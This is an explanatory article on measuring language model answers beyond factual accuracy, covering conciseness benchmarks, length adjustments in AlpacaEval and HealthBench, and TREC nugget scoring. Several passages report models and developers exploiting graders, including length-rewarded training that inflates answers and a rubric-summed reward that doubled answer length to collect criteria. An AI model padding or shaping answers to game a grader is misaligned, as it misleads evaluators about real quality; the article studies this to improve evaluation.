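# Measuring the quality of language model answers beyond factual accuracy

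## Why a correct answer can still be a poor one

A language model is a computer program that learns to write from large amounts of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them about subjects such as symptoms, contracts and homework. When researchers evaluate an answer, they usually start with accuracy, the degree to which its statements are true. They give a model a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and count how many it answers correctly.

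A correct answer can still leave out the fact its reader needed, bury that fact under paragraphs of background, or give a verdict without a reason. Accuracy is a sensible thing to measure first, since a false answer can do harm however well it is written. Measuring the other qualities takes different methods, most of which rely on someone's judgment.

### Three correct answers to one question

Asked whether melting sea ice raises the sea level, many people would answer no. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water, so they assume the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up. A US government page, *What's the difference between melting sea ice and melting land ice*, gives this answer in plain language and compares sea ice to an ice cube melting in a drink.

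The conclusion is slightly wrong. Noerdlinger and Brower (2007), in *The melting of floating ice raises the ocean level*, pointed out that the principle concerns weight, not volume. A cubic metre of sea water weighs about 1,026 kilograms, and a cubic metre of fresh water about 1,000. Ice that displaces 1,000 litres of sea water therefore melts into about 1,026 litres of nearly fresh water, and the extra 2.6% raises the water level. They tested this by melting ice in a cylinder of strong brine, where the effect is larger. They predicted an increase of 24.7 millilitres and measured 25.1. Across the whole ocean the effect is tiny. Losing all sea ice would add about 2.2 millimetres, and losing all floating ice, including the thick shelves around Antarctica, would add about 4 centimetres. Jenkins and Holland (2007), in *Melting of floating ice and sea level rise*, added that melting also cools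 the ocean, which works against the effect of dilution.

Now suppose that three chatbots answer the question. Answer A reads, in full, "Almost not at all." Answer B runs to about 350 characters:

> Yes, melting floating ice raises the sea level, but only by a tiny amount. The ice already displaces its own weight of sea water, and its fresh meltwater takes up only slightly more room than the salt water it displaced. Ice on land raises the level more because it adds new water when it melts or slides into the sea.

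Answer C contains the same four points and takes about 1,600 characters over them:

> Great question! Sea level is one of the most widely discussed topics in climate science, and many people misunderstand the role that ice plays in it. To answer properly, it helps to start with what sea ice is. Sea ice forms when the surface of the ocean freezes, which happens at about −1.8 °C, because salt lowers the freezing point of water. It covers large parts of the Arctic Ocean and the seas around Antarctica, and its extent grows in winter and shrinks in summer. Scientists have measured its extent from satellites since the late 1970s. Polar bears and seals depend on it. Sea ice floats, and a floating object displaces its own weight of water. This is Archimedes' principle, named after the Greek mathematician who, according to legend, discovered it in his bath. Because the ice already displaces its own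 weight, melting it changes the sea level very little. You can try this at home with an ice cube in a glass of water: the level stays practically the same. There is, however, one small complication. Sea ice is mostly fresh water, and fresh water is less dense than salt water. The meltwater therefore takes up slightly more room than the salt water that the ice displaced, so the level does rise, but only by a tiny amount. Ice on land is a different matter. Glaciers and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica rest on rock, so when they melt, new water flows into the sea and raises its level. In summary, melting sea ice raises the sea level only by a tiny amount, because floating ice already displaces its own weight of water, whereas melting ice on land raises it much more.

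A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in any of the three, yet few readers would call them equally good.

### What accuracy scores leave out

Multiple choice is the easiest kind of test to score, but a correct choice doesn't show whether a model could explain the answer or would have come up with it unaided. Suppose the options for the sea ice question are "By about ten metres", "By about one metre", "By about ten centimetres" and "Almost not at all". A model that picks the last one earns full credit, but someone who never saw the question might pick it too, because it is the only option that doesn't give a length.

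Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how often such guessing succeeds. They trained a small model to choose among the options of well-known benchmarks without showing it the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge with ten options per question, it chose correctly 41% of the time, against 10% by chance. A right choice is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, although the result does not prove that models guess in the same way when they do see the question. Chandak and colleagues also give a case in which a model picked the right option but answered wrongly once they took the options away. *BenchMarker* (2026) considers the test bypassed when a model finds the answer by its pattern alone, but not when it works out the missing question from the options and then answers it, since it has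 then done much of the intended work.

Matching responses against a short reference answer removes the need for answer options. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used this method in OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Every question has a single undisputed answer, and an automatic grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), who cleaned up the question set in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that models often write more than the question needs. When asked who governed Assam in the spring of 1949, one model named the right man, gave his dates of office, and added that this period fell within them. Such additions sometimes confused the grader. When the grader works as intended, the padded response earns the same mark as the name alone.

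The method also suits only some questions. "No" is a defensible reference answer to the sea ice question, and the government page gives it. A strict grader using it might mark answer B wrong for beginning with "yes", although B is the more exact answer.

For longer answers, researchers split the text into short claims and check each one against a trusted source. The usual score is precision, the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026, *Beyond Precision*). Answer A contains one claim, B about seven, and C more than twenty. All are true, so all three answers score 100%, and each claim about polar bears in C counts as much as each claim in the explanation.

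Precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) warns that omitting key information can do as much harm as stating something false. For example, an answer can truthfully tell a parent that most fevers pass on their own but leave out which signs call for a doctor. Jafari and colleagues therefore add recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer covers. Measured against the four points in B, answer A has a recall of 25%, while B and C each have 100%. Recall exposes the omissions in A but doesn't distinguish B from C, because padding an answer with true statements lowers neither precision nor recall.

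Checking an answer's claims also doesn't reveal whether the model misread the question. If the question was about sea ice, an answer only about the melting of Greenland could still pass without a mistake. Hyk, McCormick and colleagues (2025), in *From Queries to Criteria*, interviewed astronomers who had tried out a chatbot for searching their literature. One recalled a question about the typical radius of a cluster with the mass of a million billion suns. Any astronomer would know that this meant a cluster of galaxies, not stars, but the bot gave no answer until the question was worded carefully enough. Another interviewee found an answer accurate but uninformative. To these users, correctness included relevant references and faithful accounts of their contents, as well as correct facts.

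### Five dimensions, and why they conflict

A dimension is one quality on which raters judge an answer separately. Five of them cover most of what the three sea ice answers differ in, and the one thing they share:

- Accuracy, the degree to which the statements in an answer are true, is the same for A, B and C.
- Conciseness means saying what the question needs without repetition, digression or filler. It is not the same as being short. B is concise. C is not, with its bears, its bath and its closing summary. Whether A is concise or merely short depends on whether the question calls for a reason.
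- Completeness is the share of the points a good answer should contain that the answer does contain. If those are the four points in B, then A has one of them and C has all four.
- Depth is how far an answer explains, connects and qualifies its points instead of only listing them. A has none. C goes a little deeper than B, because it gives the reason why the meltwater takes up more room: fresh water is less dense.
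- Usefulness is how much an answer helps its reader to understand, decide or do what they wanted. Nobody can settle it from the text alone, without some idea of the reader.

Studies use different terms for these qualities. Some researchers call an answer's breadth "comprehensiveness" and its detail "thoroughness", and a lack of conciseness is commonly called "verbosity". Under the grading instructions in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), verbosity depends on whether a response's length suits the question. A long response to a complex question can be exactly the right length, and a correct response that lacks a helpful explanation counts as too brief.

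Improving an answer on one dimension often makes it worse on another. The sentence about density in C adds depth but also length. Readers can also like answers that they find padded. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, asked 19 engineers to compare models' answers with accepted human answers to 363 questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify the circuits of chips. The engineers found unnecessary background, summaries or asides in 69.1% of the models' answers and 5.8% of the human ones. They still preferred the model's answer for readability on 58.3% of the questions, and the human answer on 35.1%. They could see which answer came from a model, which may have influenced their judgements.

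The extra length did not guarantee completeness either. By the engineers' count, 49.0% of the models' answers failed to cover the accepted answer fully. The padded answers and the incomplete ones together come to well over 100%, so at least one answer in six must have been both. (An accepted answer is not always the only good one, as Hu and colleagues point out, so some of the "incomplete" answers may have offered a different sound solution.)

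The right balance depends on who is asking. Answer A suits someone settling a bet, while B is better for a pupil who has to explain the matter in class. The sentence about the ice cube in C may be the most valuable one in all three answers for a teacher looking for a demonstration, though it is a digression for everyone else.

In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues had 191 caregivers rate a chatbot's answers about infections in children. Before seeing any answers, the caregivers said accuracy and credibility mattered most. Once they rated real answers, usefulness had the strongest link with their overall satisfaction. Breadth of coverage had no detectable link, and many caregivers complained that answers were too long. A standard medical disclaimer raised trust when the situation was risky but lowered confidence when it was not.

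### From judgment to measurement

Researchers turn such judgments into numbers in several steps. They first choose the dimensions that matter for the particular questions and readers. They then write a rubric, a scoring guide that lists what earns points and how many. Raters, who may be subject experts, ordinary readers, or a language model standing in for them, use the rubric to score each answer. The researchers then check whether the raters agree, because if two raters using the same rubric give the same answer very different scores, the scores depend more on the raters than on the answer. Finally, the researchers decide how much weight to give each dimension and combine the ratings into one score.

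Later steps in this sequence don't correct mistakes made in earlier ones. If a rubric lists the four points about sea ice but doesn't penalize digressions, C will score the same as B, no matter how expert the raters are or how well they agree.

All this is slower and more expensive than counting right answers, and counting used to separate good models from bad ones well enough. On many older question sets, it no longer does. Haas and colleagues name TriviaQA and Natural Questions among those on which modern models score so high that the results show little about the best ones. Harder tests have problems too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

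Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. Progress on the verifiable tasks has been rapid, but in Kapoor and colleagues' first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) produced. A research paper is much harder to write than a paragraph about sea ice, but neither can be graded against an answer key. A developer who tests only against answer keys can see scores rise without learning whether the model's explanations have improved.

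## Measuring conciseness

Length alone isn't enough to rank the three sea ice answers, because A, at 18 characters, would come first regardless of who is asking. Ranking by length would also favour short answers to easy questions over long answers to hard ones. Someone who asks which medicines to stop before an operation needs a longer answer than someone who asks for the capital of Australia.

A measure of conciseness has to compare an answer's length with something else. Researchers have used a short answer written in advance, a compressed version of the answer, or the answer's score.

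### Length beyond a sufficient answer

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) presented YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts for which a brief reply is plainly enough. Sixty are meaningless or vague, such as a row of dots or the single word "help", and the best reply is a request for clarification. Another 126 ask for one fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or a single command. For each prompt, the team wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. For "Who wrote 1984?" this is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. When reviewers kept disagreeing about what was sufficient, the team rewrote or dropped the prompt.

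The YapScore of a reply is the number of characters it has beyond the minimal answer:

YapScore = max(0, L − B)

Here L is the length of the reply and B is the length of the minimal answer. A reply shorter than the minimal answer also scores zero. Borisov and colleagues score a whole model with the YapIndex, which is the average of the model's median YapScores in the three groups of prompts. They use medians so that a few very long replies don't dominate. A lower YapIndex is better.

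GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, was the least wordy of the 76 models compared. Its median excess was 18 characters on vague prompts, 36 on factual questions and 14 on code, for a YapIndex of 22.7. GPT-5.2, one of the newest models, came ninth with 86.8. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21 across 57 models). Many models were brief on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. Grok 4 Fast, for example, had a median excess of 1.5 characters on code and 153.5 on factual questions. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only the planet's name. DeepSeek V3.2 added Jupiter's diameter, mass, composition and Great Red Spot, then repeated that Jupiter is the largest.

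A model can have a low YapIndex and still give bad answers. Borisov and colleagues did not check whether the replies were correct, because they considered the factual and coding prompts trivial for any modern model. The first version of YapBench also has no questions that deserve a long answer, so a model that never wrote more than three words would do very well on it. Borisov and colleagues plan to add such questions as a control.

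The larger difficulty is deciding which answer is sufficient. If A is the minimal sufficient answer to the sea ice question, B exceeds it by roughly 300 characters and C by nearly 1,600. If B is the minimal answer, A and B both score zero and C scores about 1,250. Nearly everyone would agree on the minimal answer when the question is who wrote a novel, but not for most questions that people ask a specialist.

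### Compressing the answer itself

Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, do without a reference answer. By their definition an answer is concise if nobody can remove a word from it without harming its meaning or accuracy. To estimate how close an answer comes to this, they have a language model write three shorter versions of it: a summary in new words, a selection of the most relevant original sentences, and a pruned copy without the non-essential words. The model then checks whether each version keeps the meaning and all the names, dates and places. In simplified form, the score is the average length of the three versions as a share of the original:

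ConCISE = ⅓ × (|AS|/|A| + |ES|/|A| + |RW|/|A|)

|A| is the number of words in the answer, and |AS|, |ES| and |RW| are the numbers of words in the summary, the selected sentences and the pruned copy. (The paper defines these three as differences in length from the original, but then the formula would reward padding, so the lengths themselves must be meant.) An answer that hardly shrinks scores close to 1. One that shrinks to a fifth of its length in all three versions scores 0.2.

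To test ConCISE, Ghafari and colleagues took answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write a padded version of each, with the same facts plus filler and repetition. Three people rated the answers for conciseness from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between ConCISE and these ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, was 0.63 when GPT-4o did the shortening and between 0.47 and 0.54 with three other models. Scores from a GPT model asked directly to rate conciseness from 0 to 10 had no detectable relation to the human ratings (−0.11). In a second test, people chose the more concise of two answers. ConCISE matched their choice in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. A model asked directly to choose matched it in 39% of cases, below the 50% expected by chance.

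The 94% is probably less impressive than it looks. GPT-4o was told to make the padded answers notably longer, so if each pair contained an original and its padded version, choosing the shorter answer would have been right nearly every time. Ghafari and colleagues don't report a comparison with word count. The correlation of 0.63 is better evidence, though it is moderate and comes from one small dataset.

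ConCISE also shares YapBench's weakness of not penalizing answers for being too short. "Almost not at all" can hardly be compressed, so A would score close to 1. The check on names also makes some digressions hard to remove. A faithful compression of C would have to keep Archimedes, Greenland and the Arctic Ocean, even if the reader has no use for them. Ghafari and colleagues point out that what counts as non-essential varies by field. A disclosure that financial regulators require looks redundant to a summarizer, but a bank can't leave it out.

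### Why answers grew longer

The research institute Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. According to its figures, quoted in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) by the data company DatologyAI, average output grew about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and about fivefold a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models produced about eight times as much text as ordinary ones. These figures don't show that answers became more padded, because some of the growth, especially in reasoning models, is likely to be working that the user never has to read. Benchmark questions also differ from everyday ones.

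Training is part of the reason chatbots' visible answers have grown longer. Developers commonly train a chatbot to give answers that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. Singhal and colleagues (2024), whose result DatologyAI summarizes, replaced the learned measure of preference with a reward for length alone and still got most of the improvement that preference training normally brings. If an evaluation's graders also prefer longer answers, a developer can raise a model's ranking by making it wordier.

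### Length adjustment

A length adjustment is a correction to a score that offsets the advantage of longer answers. The best-known early version is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. In the original AlpacaEval, a language model compared each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and the score was the tested model's share of wins. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the grader's choices. Reduced to its essentials, it splits the chance of winning into two parts:

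log-odds of a win = effect of the model + effect of the difference in length

Removing the estimated effect of answer length leaves a prediction of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, this adjustment raised agreement with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Openly available models with preference training lost the most from the adjustment.

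AdapAlpaca (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024, as described by Borisov and colleagues) instead uses reference answers of about the same length as the answers under test, so scores need no correction for length afterwards. Both methods compare each answer with a second one. Many newer benchmarks grade each answer alone against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. Developers of these benchmarks now adjust scores for length at a fixed rate per character.

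### The rule in HealthBench Professional

The most influential fixed rate belongs to HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' conversations with a chatbot that OpenAI grades against criteria written by physicians. If s is the share of available points that an answer earns, then:

adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)

Each character over 2,000 lowers an answer's score by c, which is 0.0000294. An answer of 4,400 characters is 2,400 over the limit, so it loses 2,400 × 0.0000294 = 0.071, or about 7 points out of 100.

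According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company estimated c by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line to score against length. The constant is the average rate at which extra text earned points for those models, and subtracting it removes that average advantage. It does not estimate how much clinicians mind reading longer answers.

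Accounts of the rule differ on whether short answers gain points. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe only a penalty for characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI states shorter answers receive a corresponding bonus, and its published scores support this. An answer of 1,000 characters gains 2.9 points.

The length penalty depends on the benchmark. For each 500 characters beyond 2,000, an answer loses 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional. It loses 2.99 on the original HealthBench, which covers a broader range of health conversations, and 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, a selection of the original's difficult cases. The loss is only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, because models already score about 95 there and can gain little by adding text.

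An adjustment of this size can account for most of a measured improvement. Between GPT-5.5 Instant and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the HealthBench score rose by 3.6 points with the adjustment and 1.2 points without it. The other two thirds of the adjusted gain came from shorter answers, as the average length fell from 1,922 to 1,514 characters. On HealthBench Professional, the answers became slightly longer, and the score rose by 15.6 points with the adjustment and 15.9 without it.

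The rule separates sea ice answers B and C, which recall alone could not do. B would finish 3.7 points ahead because it is 1,250 characters shorter. A would gain almost 6 points for brevity, far less than it loses by leaving out three points. OpenAI mentions no limit on the bonus. Without one, an empty reply with a raw score of zero would receive 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5.3 Instant's answers scored 20.2.

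### A ranking before and after adjustment

KMed-31B, a medical model built on Google's openly available Gemma-4-31B-IT, shows how far the correction can move a ranking. Its developers scored it and three other models both ways, in each case without extended reasoning:

| Model | HealthBench Hard, unadjusted | HealthBench Hard, adjusted | HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | HealthBench Professional, adjusted |
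|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 23.0 | 18.5 | 37.9 | 34.2 |

KMed-31B ranks first on HealthBench Hard before the length adjustment and third after it. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with about 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gains from the adjustment. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment reverses the order of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging by the size of the deduction, Claude's answers averaged nearly 5,500 characters.

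The adjustment also shrinks the measured benefit of the medical training. KMed-31B beats the model it was built on by 18.9 points on HealthBench Hard without the adjustment and by 6.8 with it. On HealthBench Professional the lead falls less, from 12.3 points to 8.9.

These figures carry a caveat that applies to any use of the rule outside OpenAI. The constant describes what extra text earned for OpenAI's models under OpenAI's grader. KMed-31B's developers used a smaller grader, GPT-5-mini, and other companies' models may put more or less into each additional paragraph. If a model's long answers are unusually dense, the standard rate undercorrects for their length. For a model that mostly repeats itself, it takes away more than the repetition ever earned. (A reader who dislikes repetition may think that fair.)

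### Writing for the rule

When a benchmark deducts points for length, developers have a reason to shorten their systems' answers. Cruz and Rey-Blanco shortened the answers of MDIA, a system that answers clinical questions in several steps, including a search for evidence, a specialist's reasoning and a final check. They set a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters. Their instructions were to cut material such as preambles and transitional filler, but always keep details such as doses, time windows and warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters.

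The score rose from 61.7 to 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader but fell from 67.7 to 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both changes are smaller than the sampling error of about two points that Cruz and Rey-Blanco report for a single score, so neither is strong evidence on its own.

Cutting 1,594 characters reduces the deduction by 4.7 points, yet the GPT-5.4 score rose by only 1.1. If that score includes the deduction, as Cruz and Rey-Blanco's explanation implies, the answers must have lost about 3.6 points on the criteria themselves. The shortening seems to have removed some content that the physicians' criteria reward, while the smaller deduction more than offset the loss. Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude that the cap spared the essential clinical content, because the number of answers with a score of zero fell slightly, from 83 to 80, but an answer can lose a criterion or two without dropping to zero.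 Under this rule, a developer can raise the score by deleting any text that adds less than 2.94 points per 1,000 characters, and the text deleted from MDIA's answers had added about 2.3.

In MDIA's results, answers under 2,000 characters scored worst, averaging 47 points. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 characters averaged 71. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute the low scores to missing clinical details. That is plausible, but the system determined the length of each answer, and it may have produced shorter answers to the questions it was less able to answer. The results can't separate these explanations because the short and long answers were to different questions.

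### Do longer answers score higher because they contain more?

The main objection to length adjustment is that it penalizes substance when the longer answer contains more of it. Borisov and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Hu, Song and colleagues, who found that longer answers have an advantage in pairwise comparisons mainly because they contain more information.

A better test gives the same questions to the same model and varies only the requested length. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, did this with 406 clinical cases in Chinese. They told two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, to answer concisely, as usual or in detail. The median answer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro grew from about 500 characters to 1,900 between the concise and the detailed version, and that of Qwen3.8-Max from about 820 to 2,520.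 The share of rubric points rose with length in both models, on average by 5.8 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters. By that rate, a detailed answer earned some 8 to 10 points more than a concise one. (The rate is about twice OpenAI's, but a Chinese character carries far more meaning than a letter of the alphabet, so the two aren't comparable.)

The facts behind the objection are therefore largely correct. Physicians wrote the criteria for these cases, and the longer answers met more of them. As Zhao and colleagues note, an instruction to write in detail changes both the content and the length of a model's answer, and an adjustment based on such a slope removes both effects.

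Raw scores are not necessarily the better measure. Most lists of criteria don't deduct points for reading time, so adding one more possibly relevant remark is almost always worthwhile. An experiment during the development of KMed-31B compared two training rewards. One was the sum of the criteria that an answer met, and the other was a single overall rating from a grader that read the same criteria. After 200 steps, the model trained on the sum met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, against 72.9% for the other, and its answers had grown to about twice the length. On HealthBench Hard, it scored 56.2 before adjustment, against 50.5 for the other model, but 3.8 after adjustment, against 31.9.

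Few clinicians would want an answer twice as long for a few more remarks, but it is also hard to believe that the first model's answers were nearly worthless. The criteria don't specify how much to deduct for length, and OpenAI's constant is only a stand-in. Cruz and Rey-Blanco suggest checking the constant against clinicians' judgments of quality at different lengths. They also question whether the deduction should keep growing linearly with length, and they would exempt references and supplementary material, which make an answer longer but easier to verify.

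A moderate adjustment often doesn't change how models rank. When Zhao and colleagues applied their slope to all ten models in their benchmark, the ranking on cases built from real laboratory reports stayed the same. On cases with an explicit question, it changed slightly, with Kimi-K3 taking second place from Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro. Large reversals like KMed-31B's happen when one model writes much more than the others. Publishing both scores along with the average length, as OpenAI does, lets readers see whether a model's lead depends on the adjustment.

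### Does a demand for brevity reduce accuracy?

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the most direct evidence that asking for brevity lowers a score. Their rubric mostly counts points that an answer should contain, so the result shows that the concise answers were less complete. They were not necessarily less accurate, because an answer can miss several of these points without stating anything false.

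Where a question has one correct answer, brevity and accuracy often go together, as in two studies cited by Borisov and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that wordy answers were often less accurate than concise ones, and that models tended to be wordier when they were uncertain. Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models problems that already contained their answers. Models with preference training still wrote out long calculations and sometimes introduced errors. The wordiness that Zhang and colleagues found may be a symptom of not knowing the answer, so forcing a model to be brief wouldn't necessarily make its answers correct.

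In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, DatologyAI, which sells training data selection, compared small models that answer questions about images. Its own model, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was brief because it had been trained on a selection of concise, correct examples. It answered in about 30 tokens, or word fragments, and was right 69.1% of the time. Qwen3.5-4B, which reasons at length, used 1,284 tokens and was right 70.4% of the time. A third model, trained on the unselected data, wrote answers roughly twice as long as the concise model's and was 14.2 percentage points less accurate. This shows that a model can become briefer and more accurate at once, but it doesn't isolate the effect of brevity, because the selection also improved the quality of the examples.

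DatologyAI sorted its tests into eight groups of abilities. Ordinary wordiness didn't improve accuracy in any group, but written reasoning sometimes did. Among models with 2 billion parameters, the one that reasoned at length beat the concise one in four groups. Among those with 4 billion, the reasoning model won in only one group and the concise model won in four. Adjusting for length couldn't settle the comparison between the two larger models, because their answers overlapped in length by only 2.2%. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, almost never writes answers as short as 30 tokens, so a regression can't estimate how accurate it would be at that length.

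Asking a model to be brief may lead it to a wrong result if it shortens its reasoning, but if it shortens only the final answer, the reader mostly loses some of the content. The YapScore and OpenAI's rule both count only the final answer, so a model can reason for pages and still do well on them with a two-sentence reply.

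## Measuring completeness and depth

Shortening an answer can make it less complete by removing whole points, or shallower by removing the reasons that connect them. A list of the causes of the First World War may be complete without any depth, while a good essay on one cause has depth but leaves out the others. Researchers have had a workable method for scoring completeness for more than twenty years. Depth is harder to score, and some attempts to score it measure completeness instead.

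### Counting nuggets

The method comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long series of evaluations for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies the human assessors. In the early 2000s, its organizers wanted to test systems on questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?", for which no single phrase is the right answer. Voorhees described the pilot evaluation in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*.

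An assessor first reads all the systems' answers and writes a list of nuggets. A nugget is a fact small enough for the assessor to decide, yes or no, whether an answer contains it. The assessor marks a nugget as vital if an answer can't be good without it. The rest are optional ("okay" in TREC's terms). The assessor then ticks off the nuggets in each answer, judging by meaning instead of wording and counting repeats once. For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", one assessor listed six nuggets and marked three as vital: his acting, his accident and his treatment. One system's answer covered the acting and the accident, so its recall was two thirds.

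Recall, R, is the share of the vital nuggets that an answer contains. It can't be the whole score, because a system that returned its entire document collection would have perfect recall. Precision would normally be the share of an answer's facts that are on the list, but assessors found it unworkable to count all the facts in an answer. (Voorhees asks how many there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'".) TREC therefore used length as a rough substitute. Each nugget found, vital or optional, earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. An answer within its allowance has a precision, P, of 1. For a longer answer:

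P = 1 − (length − allowance) / length

This is the same as the allowance divided by the length, so an answer of twice its allowance has a precision of 0.5. The final score combines the two:

F = 10PR / (9P + R)

Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* gives a formula that treats recall as three times as important as precision. Including an optional nugget doesn't raise recall, but it increases the length an answer can have before its precision score falls.

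### Scoring the sea ice answers

Suppose an assessor writes four nuggets for the sea ice question:

- The sea level rises only by a tiny amount (vital).
- Floating ice already displaces its own weight of sea water (vital).
- The fresh meltwater takes up slightly more room than the salt water it displaced (vital).
- Ice on land raises the level more (optional).

The three answers then score as follows:

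| Answer | Vital nuggets | Optional nuggets | Allowance | Length without spaces | P | R | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 100 | 15 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 400 | about 260 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 400 | about 1,315 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.81 |

C loses about a fifth of its score to padding. (If spaces counted as characters, it would score 0.77.)

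Most readers would probably agree with this order, but it depends on how much weight recall gets. With equal weights for recall and precision, A would score 0.50 and C 0.47. In the pilot, recall counted five times as much as precision, which would give C 0.92 and A 0.34. Voorhees calls the value of five arbitrary and found that a terse system rose in the ranking as precision gained weight.

The order also depends on which nuggets the assessor considers vital. If only the verdict is vital, A scores 1, the same as B. Under the list above, an answer that mentions only ice on land scores zero, the same as an irrelevant answer, because optional nuggets don't count towards recall. Dang, Lin and Kelly report in *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track* that in earlier years the median score on many questions was zero.

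One remedy, the nugget pyramid, had eight assessors label the same nuggets as vital or optional, and gave a nugget more weight the more assessors called it vital. This raised the scores of 16.4% of individual answers from zero to a positive number. Averaged over all questions, the systems' scores hardly depended on whether one assessor or eight had set the weights (a correlation of 0.987). For single answers, the correlation was 0.870.

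People disagree about what belongs in an answer. *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*, by Voorhees and Dang, describes an experiment in which a person at the University of Maryland wrote down good nuggets for each of 75 questions, and NIST scored them like a system's output. The person's nuggets scored 0.299 on average, not far above the best system's 0.248. The comparison is a little unfair to the person, who sometimes included facts that the rules excluded and wrote less than the best systems did.

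Identical answers don't always get the same score. In 2004, 13 pairs of submissions contained identical answers to these open-ended questions. The average scores within a pair never differed by more than 0.012, but one pair received different scores on 12 of the 64 questions. Nugget scores are therefore much better for comparing systems over many questions than for grading one answer.

### Automatic nuggets

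A NIST assessor takes about two and a half hours to write the nuggets for one question by hand. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write them instead. They tested this method in TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search a collection of web pages and write an answer of up to 400 words from what they find.

AutoNuggetizer gives a language model passages relevant to the question and has it build up a list of at most 30 nuggets, each no longer than 12 words. The model then labels each nugget as vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important. Next, the model judges whether an answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

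This score measures only recall, so it can't distinguish B from C. The old length penalty no longer applies, and only the 400-word limit restrains wordy systems.

Pradeep and colleagues compared the program's scores for 45 submissions with those of NIST assessors, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation on which 1 again means the same order. When assessors had edited the model's nuggets and matched them by hand, tau was 0.887, which means that, leaving ties aside, both rankings put about 94% of pairs of submissions in the same order. When assessors had written the nuggets from scratch, tau was 0.727, or about 86% of pairs. The smaller number of questions explains part of the drop.

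Within a single question, agreement was much weaker. The average tau ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the comparison, which means the program and the assessors ordered roughly 70% to 75% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the program can rank systems but is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

Most of the error may come from the list of nuggets rather than the matching. When assessors edited the nuggets and the model only matched them to answers, the average tau within a question rose from 0.490 to 0.662. Editing takes about an hour per question, but a developer can then use the same list to score any number of answers.

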